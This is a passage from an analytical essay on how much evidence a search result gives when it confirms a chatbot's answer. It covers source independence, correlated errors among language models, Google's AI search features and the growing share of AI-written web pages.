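Other designs make it harder to accept an answer without thinking, for example by making users wait before they see the AI's explanation. In an earlier study that Vasconcelos and colleagues review, people using such designs accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer right ones. The designs raised both d and f, so they would be most useful where p is high. Participants tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which gives companies little commercial reason to adopt them.

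A model can also reduce the need for checks by declining to answer when it doesn't know. Gemini 4 Argon answered only about 2% of Artificial Analysis' questions wrongly, but left about half unanswered. Someone who needed one of the missing answers would still have to look it up, but would know to do so.

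## What agreement between two sources proves

A search result that matches a chatbot's answer is evidence for that answer only to the extent that the search makes errors independently of the chatbot. If the search would repeat the chatbot's mistake, the user would see a match whether the answer was right or wrong.

### Several copies of the morning paper

In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein describes someone who isn't sure when a train leaves and checks by picturing the timetable page from memory. Wittgenstein objects that justification "consists in appealing to something independent", and that the remembered page can't confirm the remembered time if nothing can test the memory of the page. He compares this check to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure its news is true.

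A second copy of a newspaper might show a word that was smudged in the first, but it would repeat any false report. A rival newspaper would be a better check, unless both papers had printed the same story from a news agency.

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks when a novice should be swayed by the number of experts on one side of a dispute. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who has heard the guru's opinion learns nothing more from hearing a follower's, even though the follower is right just as often as the guru.

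Goldman makes the point with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim in light of new evidence. What matters is how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. When two experts agree, this ratio is the product of two others:

- the chance that the first expert would assert the claim if it were true, divided by the chance if it were false
- the chance that the second would agree with the first if the claim were true, divided by the chance if it were false

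A blind follower always agrees with the guru, so the second ratio is 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who agrees only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

A second expert's agreement adds evidence for a claim only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The expert may have reached the conclusion by a separate route, like a second eyewitness, or may have heard the first expert's reasons and looked for faults in them.

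### Partly dependent sources

Coady (2007) argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's argument relies on an illegitimate assumption, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the view that more experts hold. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, agrees with Goldman that a blind copy adds no evidence, but shows that a partly dependent source still can.

In his example, two students, Beth and Chad, each answer five-sixths of logic questions correctly. If they work independently, the chance that both are right is 25/36 and the chance that both are wrong is 1/36. When they agree, they are therefore right with probability 25/26, or about 96%. If Chad always copies Beth, their shared answer is right only 83% of the time. If he sometimes copies her, the probability is between those two figures.

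A copied answer can also add evidence if the copier checks it. Suppose Chad copies every answer from Beth but finds and corrects half of her mistakes. When their answers match, the shared answer is right about 91% of the time.

Barnett also shows that sources can be dependent without any contact between them. If millions of people judge the sex of chickens by the same 90% reliable method and never misapply it, their unanimous verdict on a chicken is still only 90% reliable, because all the other verdicts can be predicted from any one of them. Language models that different companies train on much the same text could be dependent in the same way. But if two sources have complementary strengths and rarely fail on the same questions, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between independent sources.

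Independence is an imperfect guide to the value of a second source. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, criticises an earlier proof that agreement is more reliable when experts decide autonomously. Dependent experts agree more often, and the proof depends on the assumption that all of this extra agreement is on falsehoods. If it were all on truths instead, the result would be reversed. To know what agreement is worth, we need to know how often the sources would agree on a false claim.

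### The calculation

Suppose a chatbot and a search engine each give the right answer 80% of the time. On a fraction r of questions, the search engine repeats the chatbot's answer, perhaps because both rely on the same page. On the rest, their errors are independent, and when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer a quarter of the time, as would happen if each question had four equally likely wrong answers.

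They can agree on the right answer in two ways:

- The search repeats a right answer, with probability 0.8r.
- The search works independently and both are right, with probability (1 − r) × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64(1 − r).

They can also agree on a wrong answer in two ways:

- The search repeats a wrong answer, with probability 0.2r.
- The search works independently and both make the same mistake, with probability (1 − r) × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.01(1 − r).

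By Bayes' rule, the chance that a shared answer is right is the probability of agreeing on a right answer divided by the probability of agreeing at all:

[0.8r + 0.64(1 − r)] ÷ [0.8r + 0.64(1 − r) + 0.2r + 0.01(1 − r)]

If the search never repeats the chatbot (r = 0), the probability that an answer they agree on is right is 0.64 ÷ 0.65, or 98.5%. If r = 0.5, they agree on a right answer with probability 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.72 and on a wrong one with probability 0.1 + 0.005 = 0.105, so an agreed answer is right with probability 0.72 ÷ 0.825, or 87.3%. If r = 1, that probability is 0.8 ÷ 1, or 80%, so the user knows no more than before the search.

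When the chatbot is wrong, an independent search makes the same mistake with probability 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%, and contradicts the chatbot the other 95% of the time. A search that repeats the chatbot never contradicts it, so the overall chance of a contradiction is 0.95(1 − r), where r is the probability that the search repeats the chatbot. This chance falls from 95% at r = 0 to 47.5% at r = 0.5 and zero at r = 1.

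| r | How often the two agree | Chance a shared answer is right | Chance search contradicts a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 98.5% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 74% | 92.2% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 82.5% | 87.3% | 47.5% |
| 0.75 | 91% | 83.3% | 24% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 0% |

The more search results repeat a chatbot's answers, the more often the two agree and the less their agreement proves. Someone who judged the chatbot by how often a search confirmed its answers would therefore trust it most when the search was only repeating them.

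When a question has many possible wrong answers, two sources are less likely to give the same wrong one by chance. For example, they are unlikely to invent the same dissertation title independently. But this helps little if copying is common. If independent mistakes matched only one time in a hundred, the chance that a shared answer is right would rise from 98.5% to 99.9% with no copying (r = 0), but only from 87.3% to 87.8% with copying half the time (r = 0.5).

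### Why disagreement remains informative

In this example, the search can contradict the chatbot only when it works independently. On those questions, the chatbot is right and the search is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The chatbot is wrong and the search gives a different answer with probability 0.2 × 0.95, or 0.19. A contradiction therefore lowers the chance that the chatbot is right from 80% to 0.16 ÷ 0.35, or about 46%.

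This figure is the same for every value of r below 1. Copying makes contradictions rarer but doesn't change how informative each one is. A contradiction is a good reason to look for a better source, but not to switch to the search's answer, which is also right only 46% of the time when the two disagree. Both are wrong in the remaining 9% of cases.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a system for comparing models on the same application, similarly calls agreement between models weak evidence of correctness, because they share training data, and disagreement strong evidence that something needs checking. In one task, the developers tried a second model for cost reasons, and it disagreed with the first on a single item. The disagreement exposed a wrong translation that the system had already accepted.

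A second model can help catch errors that the first makes confidently. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how much probability a second model assigns to the wording of the first one's answer. An answer is more likely to be wrong when that probability is low.

Some disagreement is only random, however. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, when he writes the opposite. He is right more often than not, but someone who already knows Beth's answer learns from his only whether he rolled a six. A chatbot's wording is also partly random, so two replies can differ even when they are based on the same evidence.

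### Three routes to a shared error

A chatbot and a search engine can make the same mistake because they use the same model, index or underlying page. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) describes similar cases in groups of AI agents that vote on decisions: copies of one model that share a fault, different models that read the same corrupted data, and separate data stores that all derive from one corrupted database.

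If the chatbot's answer and an AI answer on the results page come from the same model, both can contain an error that isn't in any document. The model may have learned a misconception in training, or it may consistently misread a certain kind of sentence. A source that doesn't use a language model avoids this problem.

A shared index can mislead even two very different models. If a chatbot and the user both search the same provider's index, neither will find the best page on the subject when that index lacks it. Link-only results don't help, because they come from the same index, but a library catalogue or another company's index might.

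Even search engines with separate indexes can lead to pages that share a source. A chatbot and a blogger could both copy the wrong title for Kalai's thesis from Microsoft Research's website. A user who found the blog through a different search engine would then seem to have confirmed the chatbot's answer. AI-written pages can spread a mistake in the same way. Such copying is hard to notice because the pages may have different owners and wording, so the user has to trace the claim to its source.

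Sharing a source isn't harmful if the source is right. A chatbot and a search that both relied on the thesis's title page would agree on the correct title, and the user would need no further confirmation. The reliability of their answer depends on the quality of that page, regardless of how many copies of it the user finds.

The same two services can also be independent on one question and dependent on another. Barnett argues that we should assess individual opinions for dependence, rather than the people who hold them. Similarly, the value of r for Google and ChatGPT depends on the claim being checked. It may be close to zero for a well-documented fact and close to 1 for a claim that comes from a single press release.

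### How often language models make the same mistake

Researchers have measured shared errors between language models much more often than between a chatbot and a search engine. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. It compares each pair of models only on questions that both got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on most questions by being right.

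On the smaller leaderboard, Helm, each question had three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrong would have picked the same option a third of the time by chance. They did so 60% of the time. On the larger leaderboard, from HuggingFace, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but so did accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A user who checks one chatbot's answer with another company's chatbot could therefore be asking a near-copy of the first.

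Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models' answers tended to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it made the same mistake. Someone who asks a second chatbot to check the first faces the same problem.

Newer models still share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two responses to a prompt was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. Two of them were wrong on the same item 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

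If two judges are each right 92% of the time, and the second is wrong in about 60% of the cases where the first is wrong, a verdict they agree on is only about 95% likely to be correct. If their errors were independent, it would be 99% likely to be correct.

Hossain and colleagues express this loss as an effective number of independent judges, n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ], where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The table gives their results on the same 400 pairs of responses. The weaker judges are small models that anyone can download.

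| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five weaker models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six stronger and five weaker models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Strong and weak models shared few errors, so combining them gave the most independent evidence. The combination was still less accurate than GPT, Claude and Grok alone. A second source can make mostly different errors from the first and still be too unreliable to improve the answer.

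Some of the errors that strong models appear to share may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, good models will agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the reference answers barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges. But strong models make few errors, so a small number of bad reference answers could matter more for them.

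Shared errors also appear on questions of fact. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. That comparison is a little unfair to voting, since users don't know in advance which model will do best. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often missed it. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them.

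Many answers to a numerical question can carry little more information than one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when different small models made rough estimates, their errors had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty such estimates carry about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some of this correlation may be unavoidable, because an unexpected event surprises every forecaster who has the same information.

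Asking one model the same question repeatedly does little to confirm its answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed experiments in which GPT-4.1 answered difficult science questions fifty times each. Its most common answer was right for 48% of the questions. For questions on which at least 80% of its replies agreed, the figure was still only 52%.

Other results are more encouraging. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that pairs of the more accurate models it tested disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions in a broad academic test, so asking a second model often shows that an answer may be wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between separately trained models can select correct answers better than a model trained to grade reasoning, depending on how much the separately trained models' errors differ.

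### What these tests leave out about search

These tests compare language models with one another, so their figures can't be used as r for a chatbot and a search engine. Search results that only list links involve no second model that could make the same error, although the linked pages may contain it. Retrieval could make shared errors rarer or more common, because two models that would answer differently without it will agree once they use the same page, whether that page is right or wrong.

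Chance agreement on a mistake should be rarer outside multiple-choice tests, which limit every model to the same few wrong answers. Test makers also tend to choose hard questions, which may have especially tempting wrong answers.

The search experiments don't show how often a search repeats the mistakes that chatbots make in ordinary use, because Nahar and colleagues had a model invent errors and Yazan and colleagues took theirs from search results.

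Researchers could measure how much agreement proves by collecting real chatbot answers, both right and wrong, searching for each original question, and counting how often the top results supported the chatbot's answer in each group. If the results supported 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a match would make the odds that an answer was right nine times as high. If they supported 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, a match would make the odds only 1.5 times as high.

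## AI answers on the search results page

Someone who looks up a chatbot's answer on Google will often see a second AI answer before any links. How much the second answer adds depends on whether the two answers share a model, a search index or source pages. Gemini and AI Mode can share all three. ChatGPT and AI Overviews use different companies' models, but OpenAI has reportedly used Google's search results in ChatGPT.

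### How the results page changed

In May 2024, Google announced AI-generated answers for US searches. Michigan Public's *Ask AI or just Google it?* (2026) describes this as one of the biggest updates to Google's search engine in 25 years. The answers became AI Overviews, which now appear above the links. Google launched AI Mode in March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers, according to PPC Land. It opened AI Mode to all US adults that May, and by October the feature was available in more than 200 countries and territories.

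Google's *Just ask anything* then announced that people could ask a follow-up question under an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode, and that Gemini 3 would be the default model for AI Overviews worldwide. The easiest next step for someone who doubts an overview is now to ask Gemini more questions, which may not involve opening a page.

In May 2026, Google presented a redesign as "AI Search", with a search box that has room for long questions and accepts images, files and browser tabs. *Google Shifts to AI Search, Heralding Major Change* (Schneid, 2026) describes an AI-generated summary replacing the classic list of links. Google said that people would still get a range of results. The new box also suggests ways to phrase a question, which could help or harm a check of a chatbot's answer, since the wording of a query affects which pages come back.

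These features reach a large share of the people who use the internet. Pichai (2026) reported in *I/O 2026* more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews, 1 billion for AI Mode and 900 million for the Gemini app. By October, the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The figures don't show how much people rely on the answers, because someone who glances at one overview a month still counts as a user.

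That October, Google also added more links within the text of AI Overviews and AI Mode replies, according to *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites* (Gangwar, 2026). In its announcement, *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (Budaraju, 2026), Google also promised more context about sources. Links beside individual sentences make it easier to see which page is supposed to support which claim.

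On 12 November 2026, Google brought a new model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, to Search worldwide and made it the default in AI Mode for all users. Google also uses it for the hardest AI Overview questions (Southern, 2026, *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*). Paying subscribers can choose another model, Gemini 4 Carbon.

A few days later, the header of AI Mode stopped showing which Gemini model was in use. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* that Rajan Patel, a Google vice president, confirmed the change was intentional but said the company was considering how to bring back an indicator. Without a label, it is harder to tell whether a second answer comes from the same model as the first.

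Google was also testing versions of Search with fewer ways to open AI Mode. *Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again* (Schwartz, 2026) shows screenshots of a results page without the AI Mode tab and of an AI Overview without its "Ask anything" box. The AI Mode button had already disappeared from some people's Google homepage. Schwartz couldn't reproduce the missing tab, and Google often hides features from some users as a test.

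### What each check shares

The table compares four ways of checking an answer. The last column gives the errors that each check is best placed to catch.

| Check | Models | Index | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, then AI Mode | Both Gemini, sometimes the same version | Google's for both | Facts that Gemini invented without searching |
| ChatGPT, then an AI Overview | OpenAI's and Google's | Partly shared, at least in 2025 | Mistakes that only one company's model makes |
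| Gemini, then link-only results | No second model writes an answer | Google's for both | Inventions and misread pages |
| ChatGPT, then link-only results | No second model writes an answer | Partly shared, at least in 2025 | Inventions and misread pages |

**Gemini and AI Mode** have the most in common. The day Gemini 3.5 Flash became AI Mode's default, Pichai announced that it was available across Google's products, so the Gemini app and AI Mode could have been running the same model. The two may now run different versions, but Hossain and colleagues compared three versions of Gemini and found that they also share errors.

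Checking Gemini's answer in AI Mode can still help if the answer came from Gemini's training alone. If Gemini made up a title for Adam Kalai's dissertation, for example, AI Mode could find the real one because it searches the web before answering. But if Gemini had already searched the web, AI Mode would use the same index and might well find the same pages. Both might then copy the wrong title from Microsoft Research's page.

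But the pages won't always match. AI Mode breaks a complicated question into smaller searches. *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers* (Sood, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a light laptop with a long battery life that can edit video. Small changes in how the model divides this question could lead it to different reviews. Different reviews give the user some new evidence, though the same kind of model chooses the searches and interprets the results.

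**ChatGPT and AI Overviews** run on models from different companies, which removes one obvious source of shared error. Whether they also search different indexes is harder to establish, because OpenAI has used several suppliers:

- **2024:** When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature, it relied on other companies' search engines, including Microsoft's Bing, according to Fortune (2024).
- **2025:** OpenAI was using Google results that a company called SerpApi had scraped from the web, two people with knowledge of the matter told The Information. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Challenging Google* quotes the report, in which one of them said the data helped ChatGPT answer questions about news, sports and stock markets.
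- **August 2026:** OpenAI had its own search index. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Search Index Serves Small Sites Too, Data Shows*, reported that this index treated sites with and without OpenAI licensing deals alike.
- **October 2026:** News publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft alleged in a court brief that Microsoft had sold OpenAI a copy of the Bing index, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026). This is one side's claim, not a court's finding.

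The 2025 report is the best evidence of an overlap with Google, but it doesn't show how large the overlap was or whether it continues. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT’s answers came from Google Search after all* said at the time that OpenAI might still be using the scraped results. Google has since sued SerpApi, and it refiled its claims in August 2026, according to *ChatGPT's Index, GA Benchmarks, Google Refiles Complaint* (Southern, 2026).

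Overlap on news is a particular concern for checking because, when a false story is new, two systems that search the same index could easily encounter the same data void.

Palazzolo's *Meet the Google-Scraping Startup Used by ChatGPT, Cursor and Perplexity* also links Perplexity, an AI search company, to SerpApi. TechCrunch reported in March 2025 that Anthropic appeared to be using Brave, a search engine with its own index, for Claude's web searches. If so, Google was a more independent way to check Claude's answers than Gemini's.

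**Link-only results** remove the second model's answer from the check. Users read the pages themselves, so they can notice that a chatbot misquoted a source or combined two people with similar names. But they still depend on Google's index and ranking, so they may open the same misleading page that Gemini used.

### Whether people look past the summary

An AI Overview does less harm to a check if people use it to find and open the pages it links to, but most people don't seem to do that. Chapekis and Lieb (2025) analysed 900 US adults' browsing data from March 2025 for the Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages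 that had one.

People were also more likely to stop browsing altogether after seeing a page with a summary (26% of pages) than one without (16%).

The summaries may not have caused all of this difference, because Google showed them more often for longer searches. Only 8% of searches of one or two words produced a summary, compared with 53% of searches of ten words or more. Someone who types a full question may want only a quick fact, and so have less reason to open a website than someone who types "Facebook". An experiment that hid summaries from randomly chosen users could separate the effect of the summaries from the effect of the kind of search.

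Even without a summary, people clicked on an ordinary result only 15% of the time. Many must have found what they wanted in the snippets, changed their query or given up. Conventional search therefore didn't guarantee a careful check either.

More recent figures support this. PPC Land reports SISTRIX search analytics data showing that the share of searchers who click on Google's first result fell from 27% to 11% as AI features expanded. *Court Filing Quotes OpenAI Engineer* (Southern, 2026) describes a court brief that quotes an OpenAI engineer as saying users "won't click" links. The brief also cites Microsoft data showing lower click rates in its Bing chatbot than in ordinary search. One side chose the evidence in the brief, but it is consistent with Yazan and colleagues' observation that people rarely opened a chatbot's links.

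None of these figures is specific to people checking a chatbot's answers. Such people may be more careful than other searchers. But they probably type full questions, which are the searches most likely to produce an overview. They also have little reason to open a page if the overview agrees with the chatbot, so they could miss an error that both make.

Eddy reports that 59% of American adults in Pew's August 2026 survey said they came across AI summaries often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. Some of the increase may come from people noticing the summaries more. Another 9% weren't sure how often they saw one, so some people may be reading AI answers without recognising them.

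### How often AI Overviews are wrong

In the most direct test of their accuracy, AI Overviews answered 85% of questions correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved them to Gemini 3. The AI company Oumi ran 4,326 questions from a public test called SimpleQA through Google at the request of The New York Times, which reported the results in April 2026.

The answers became harder to confirm over the same period. The linked pages didn't fully support 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February. A user who opened the links to check a correct overview would often have failed to find the evidence for it, and might have rejected it.

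Google objected that the test contained errors and didn't reflect what people search for. SimpleQA's questions were chosen because language models found them difficult, so the error rate on ordinary searches is probably lower. Google has also introduced newer models since February. But the test's questions have short factual answers that are easy to get slightly wrong, so they are the kind people might take to a search engine after a chatbot's reply.

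Health questions are a harder case because a good answer often includes a warning. Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, ran 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care. Only 11% of the overviews included a medical safeguard, such as advice to see a doctor. Google also displays featured snippets, which are prominent extracts from web pages. When an overview and a featured snippet appeared on the same results page, they were inconsistent in 33% of cases. A visible conflict gives people a reason to investigate, though it doesn't show which one is wrong.

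### Whether cited pages support the answers

A citation is useful for checking only if the page is reliable and says what the AI claims. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues tested both conditions in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025). They took 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on health, climate change, US politics, local issues and the war in Ukraine, and put each one to four chat assistants in six ways. The user wanted to verify the claim in three of these and already believed it in the other three.

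The researchers rated the cited websites mainly with scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news outlets. They then had a language model split each reply into statements and judge whether the cited pages supported them. The table shows the results, with unrated websites left out of the first two columns.

| Assistant | Credible sources | Low-credibility sources | Statements supported by cited pages | Chats citing disinformation |
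|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 75% | 2.3% | 83% | 14% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 71% | 2.0% | 85% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 86% | 0.7% | 86% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80% | 1.1% | 74% | 4% |

Low-credibility sources were rare, but about one in seven ChatGPT conversations still cited a disinformation site. One reason is that GPT-5 cited an average of 20 sources per conversation, while Perplexity cited six. A system that reads more pages is more likely to find the right one, but also to include a bad one. For claims about the war in Ukraine, the four assistants cited about 130 disinformation sources in total, roughly three-quarters of which had ties to Russian propaganda outlets.

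Between 14% and 26% of the statements lacked support in the cited pages. In a reply with ten factual statements, a reader would be unable to confirm one to three by following the links. These statements aren't necessarily false, since a model may give correct information that its sources don't mention. A page that supports a statement can also be wrong. Vykopal and colleagues found that when Qwen Chat used an unreliable source, about 60% of the statements in its reply were based on unreliable evidence.

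The support figures are approximate. The researchers gave the judging model only the five most relevant passages for each statement, so it may have missed support elsewhere on a page. But they compared uncited parts of a reply with every source in the conversation, which is probably more generous than a reader would be.

When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, 86% of its rated sources were credible, compared with 70% when it didn't. ChatGPT switched to reasoning automatically, and did so in only 58 of 600 conversations, so the questions may have differed too. The study covered assistants from late 2025 and didn't include AI Overviews or AI Mode. It therefore shows what can go wrong when a model cites web pages, but doesn't give an error rate for Google's current search.

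### The case that AI search corrects more than it corrupts

The same study also has some of the best evidence for AI search. ChatGPT cited at least one fact-checking site in about 89% of conversations, even though half of the prompts came from a user who believed the false claim. An AI system that looks for fact-checks without being asked could protect people who search with the wording of a false story, as some did in the news experiments by Aslett and colleagues.

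The comparison isn't entirely fair, because fact-checkers had already checked every claim in the chatbot study, while many of the news stories were only days old. AI search should do best when someone has published a good correction and the user doesn't know how to find it. It has less information to draw on when no correction exists.

Google also says that its newer model, Gemini 3, runs more searches for each question and finds relevant pages that Search may previously have missed.

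AI search can reduce errors even if it shares many of them with the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot gets 150 of 1,000 questions wrong and AI search gets 90 wrong, including 60 that the chatbot also got wrong. A user who always uses the AI search answer will correct 90 of the chatbot's errors and introduce 30 new ones, which leaves 90 errors instead of 150. If the two systems shared only 10 errors, the user would correct 140 and introduce 80, and still end up with 90.

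In this example, the benefit of switching to the search's answer depends on how accurate the search is, not on how independent it is of the chatbot. Independence matters when the two answers match and the user wants to know how much to trust them.

The benefit disappears if the chatbot is more accurate than the search. If the chatbot gets only 50 of the 1,000 questions wrong, a user who always follows the search will end up with 90 errors. This could happen to someone who pays for one of the best models, lets it search the web, and then checks its answer against a free overview written by a faster, weaker model.

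### What keeps a separate check available

Google's "Web" tab is the simplest way to avoid a second AI answer. Google introduced it in May 2024, at about the same time as AI Overviews. Users have to select the tab, so people who don't know it exists will see whatever Google puts on the main page.

A search engine provides a more independent check if it uses a different index from the chatbot's. Bing, Brave and Mojeek each maintain their own index, while DuckDuckGo gets most of its ordinary links from Bing. Bing is a sensible check on Gemini, but it may be a poor one on Microsoft's Copilot, which uses Bing itself. ChatGPT reportedly uses both Bing and Google, so no large search engine is clearly separate from it. A source outside general web search, such as a library catalogue or a court database, avoids much of this uncertainty.

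Competition law could affect how many separate indexes survive. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Google to give rival search engines access, on fair terms, to data on rankings, queries and clicks. In January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google should do this, including whether AI chatbot providers should qualify for access.

Sharing Google's data could help or hurt checking. Small search engines see few rare queries, so the data could help them improve and stay in business. But if they use clicks from Google's users to learn how to rank pages, their results may resemble Google's more closely. Giving the data to chatbot companies could improve their answers but also make a Google search a less independent check on them.

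Regulators have also looked at whether publishers can keep their pages out of AI answers. Google has long let a site block the use of its text in AI Overviews, but the same setting removes the site's ordinary snippets, which can reduce its traffic. In December 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Google uses publishers' work in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them fairly or giving them a real chance to refuse. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, which allows the regulator to impose special rules on the company. In January 2026, the regulator proposed that publishers be able to opt out of AI Overviews while staying in ordinary results.

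An opt-out of this kind would make the links a more independent check, because some would lead to pages the overview hadn't used. It could also make the overview worse if careful news organisations withdrew and low-quality sites didn't, because Google's AI would have poorer evidence. This would hurt people who read only the overview.

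## AI-written pages in search results

Google's "Web" tab removes the AI Overview from a results page, but a language model may have written some of the pages that remain. Suppose a blogger asks ChatGPT for the title of Adam Kalai's thesis, ChatGPT invents one, and the blogger publishes it in an article about him. Google then indexes the article. Someone who later gets the same title from ChatGPT and looks it up will find the article, which appears to be independent confirmation. A chatbot that searches the web may also find and cite it.

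This can happen without anyone lying, and the blogger may never learn that the title was wrong. Although the link-only results contain no AI answer, the user still ends up checking ChatGPT's answer against other ChatGPT output.

### How much of the web is AI-written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The estimate is based on a sample of 5.1 million pages in many languages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The share has grown by about eight percentage points a year since early 2025, nearly twice as fast as in the two years before.

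Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* gives a much lower figure, 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. A likely reason for the gap is that Pew counted only the pages its detection software flagged, while Visokay and colleagues adjusted their estimate for the detectors' mistakes. Pew's restriction to English can't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages.

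Both figures include many pages older than ChatGPT. Pew found signs of AI authorship in more than a third of the pages published since its release. The share is higher for new articles. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by José Luis Paredes and three colleagues at a marketing firm, classified 55,400 English-language articles with three detectors. AI had written most of the text in about half of those published in the first quarter of 2026. That proportion has barely changed since early 2025, but the AI-written share of the whole web still rises as new articles accumulate.

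Visokay and colleagues found AI-written text on 11.6% of pages from the most prominent domains, such as those of large institutions, and on 27.5% of pages from the least prominent, which include small businesses and personal sites. Pew found it on only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages, so a university catalogue is still a good place to look up a thesis. Newspapers are less safe than they may seem. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports AI use in about 9% of more than 185,000 articles from the summer of 2025, with a much lower rate at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000.

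### What reaches search results and chatbots

AI-written articles seem to be less common in Google's results than among new articles. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* covers the first two pages of results for 31,493 search terms, collected in June 2025. A detector classed 14% of all the articles as AI-written, and 7% of the articles ranked first. In Graphite's own test, the detector wrongly flagged about 4% of human-written articles. If that rate held here, the true figures would be nearer 10% and 3%.

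Graphite concludes that AI-written articles perform badly in search. Its comparison of search results with new articles exaggerates this, because search results include many pages from before ChatGPT, which are almost certainly human work. Graphite also found that human pages tended to rank higher than AI-written ones for the same search terms. But older pages have had longer to attract links, so this doesn't prove that Google recognises AI text and demotes it.

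In 2025, Bing showed little sign of ranking AI-written sites lower than others. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 10,000 how-to questions taken from the titles of wikiHow articles. For 44% of the questions, at least one of Bing's top ten results led to a site whose text was mostly AI-written. Such sites made up 13.6% of the sites the researchers could classify, and they typically ranked 12th, compared with 11th for other sites.

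Estimates of the AI-written share vary much more for the pages that chatbots cite. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four chatbots. Of the cited pages they could read, they classed about 16% as AI-written, ranging from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot. However, in *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) classed 42.7% of ChatGPT's cited pages as at least partly AI-written in June 2026, up from 38.9% in January.

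The questions probably account for much of the difference. Druck and Smith mostly asked for comparisons of products, businesses or places, such as the best restaurants in a city, and companies have a commercial reason to publish such comparisons. On their other questions, the June figure was 27.5%. Someone who checks a chatbot's shopping advice is therefore more likely to come across AI-written pages than someone who checks a point about health or politics.

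### What the detectors miss

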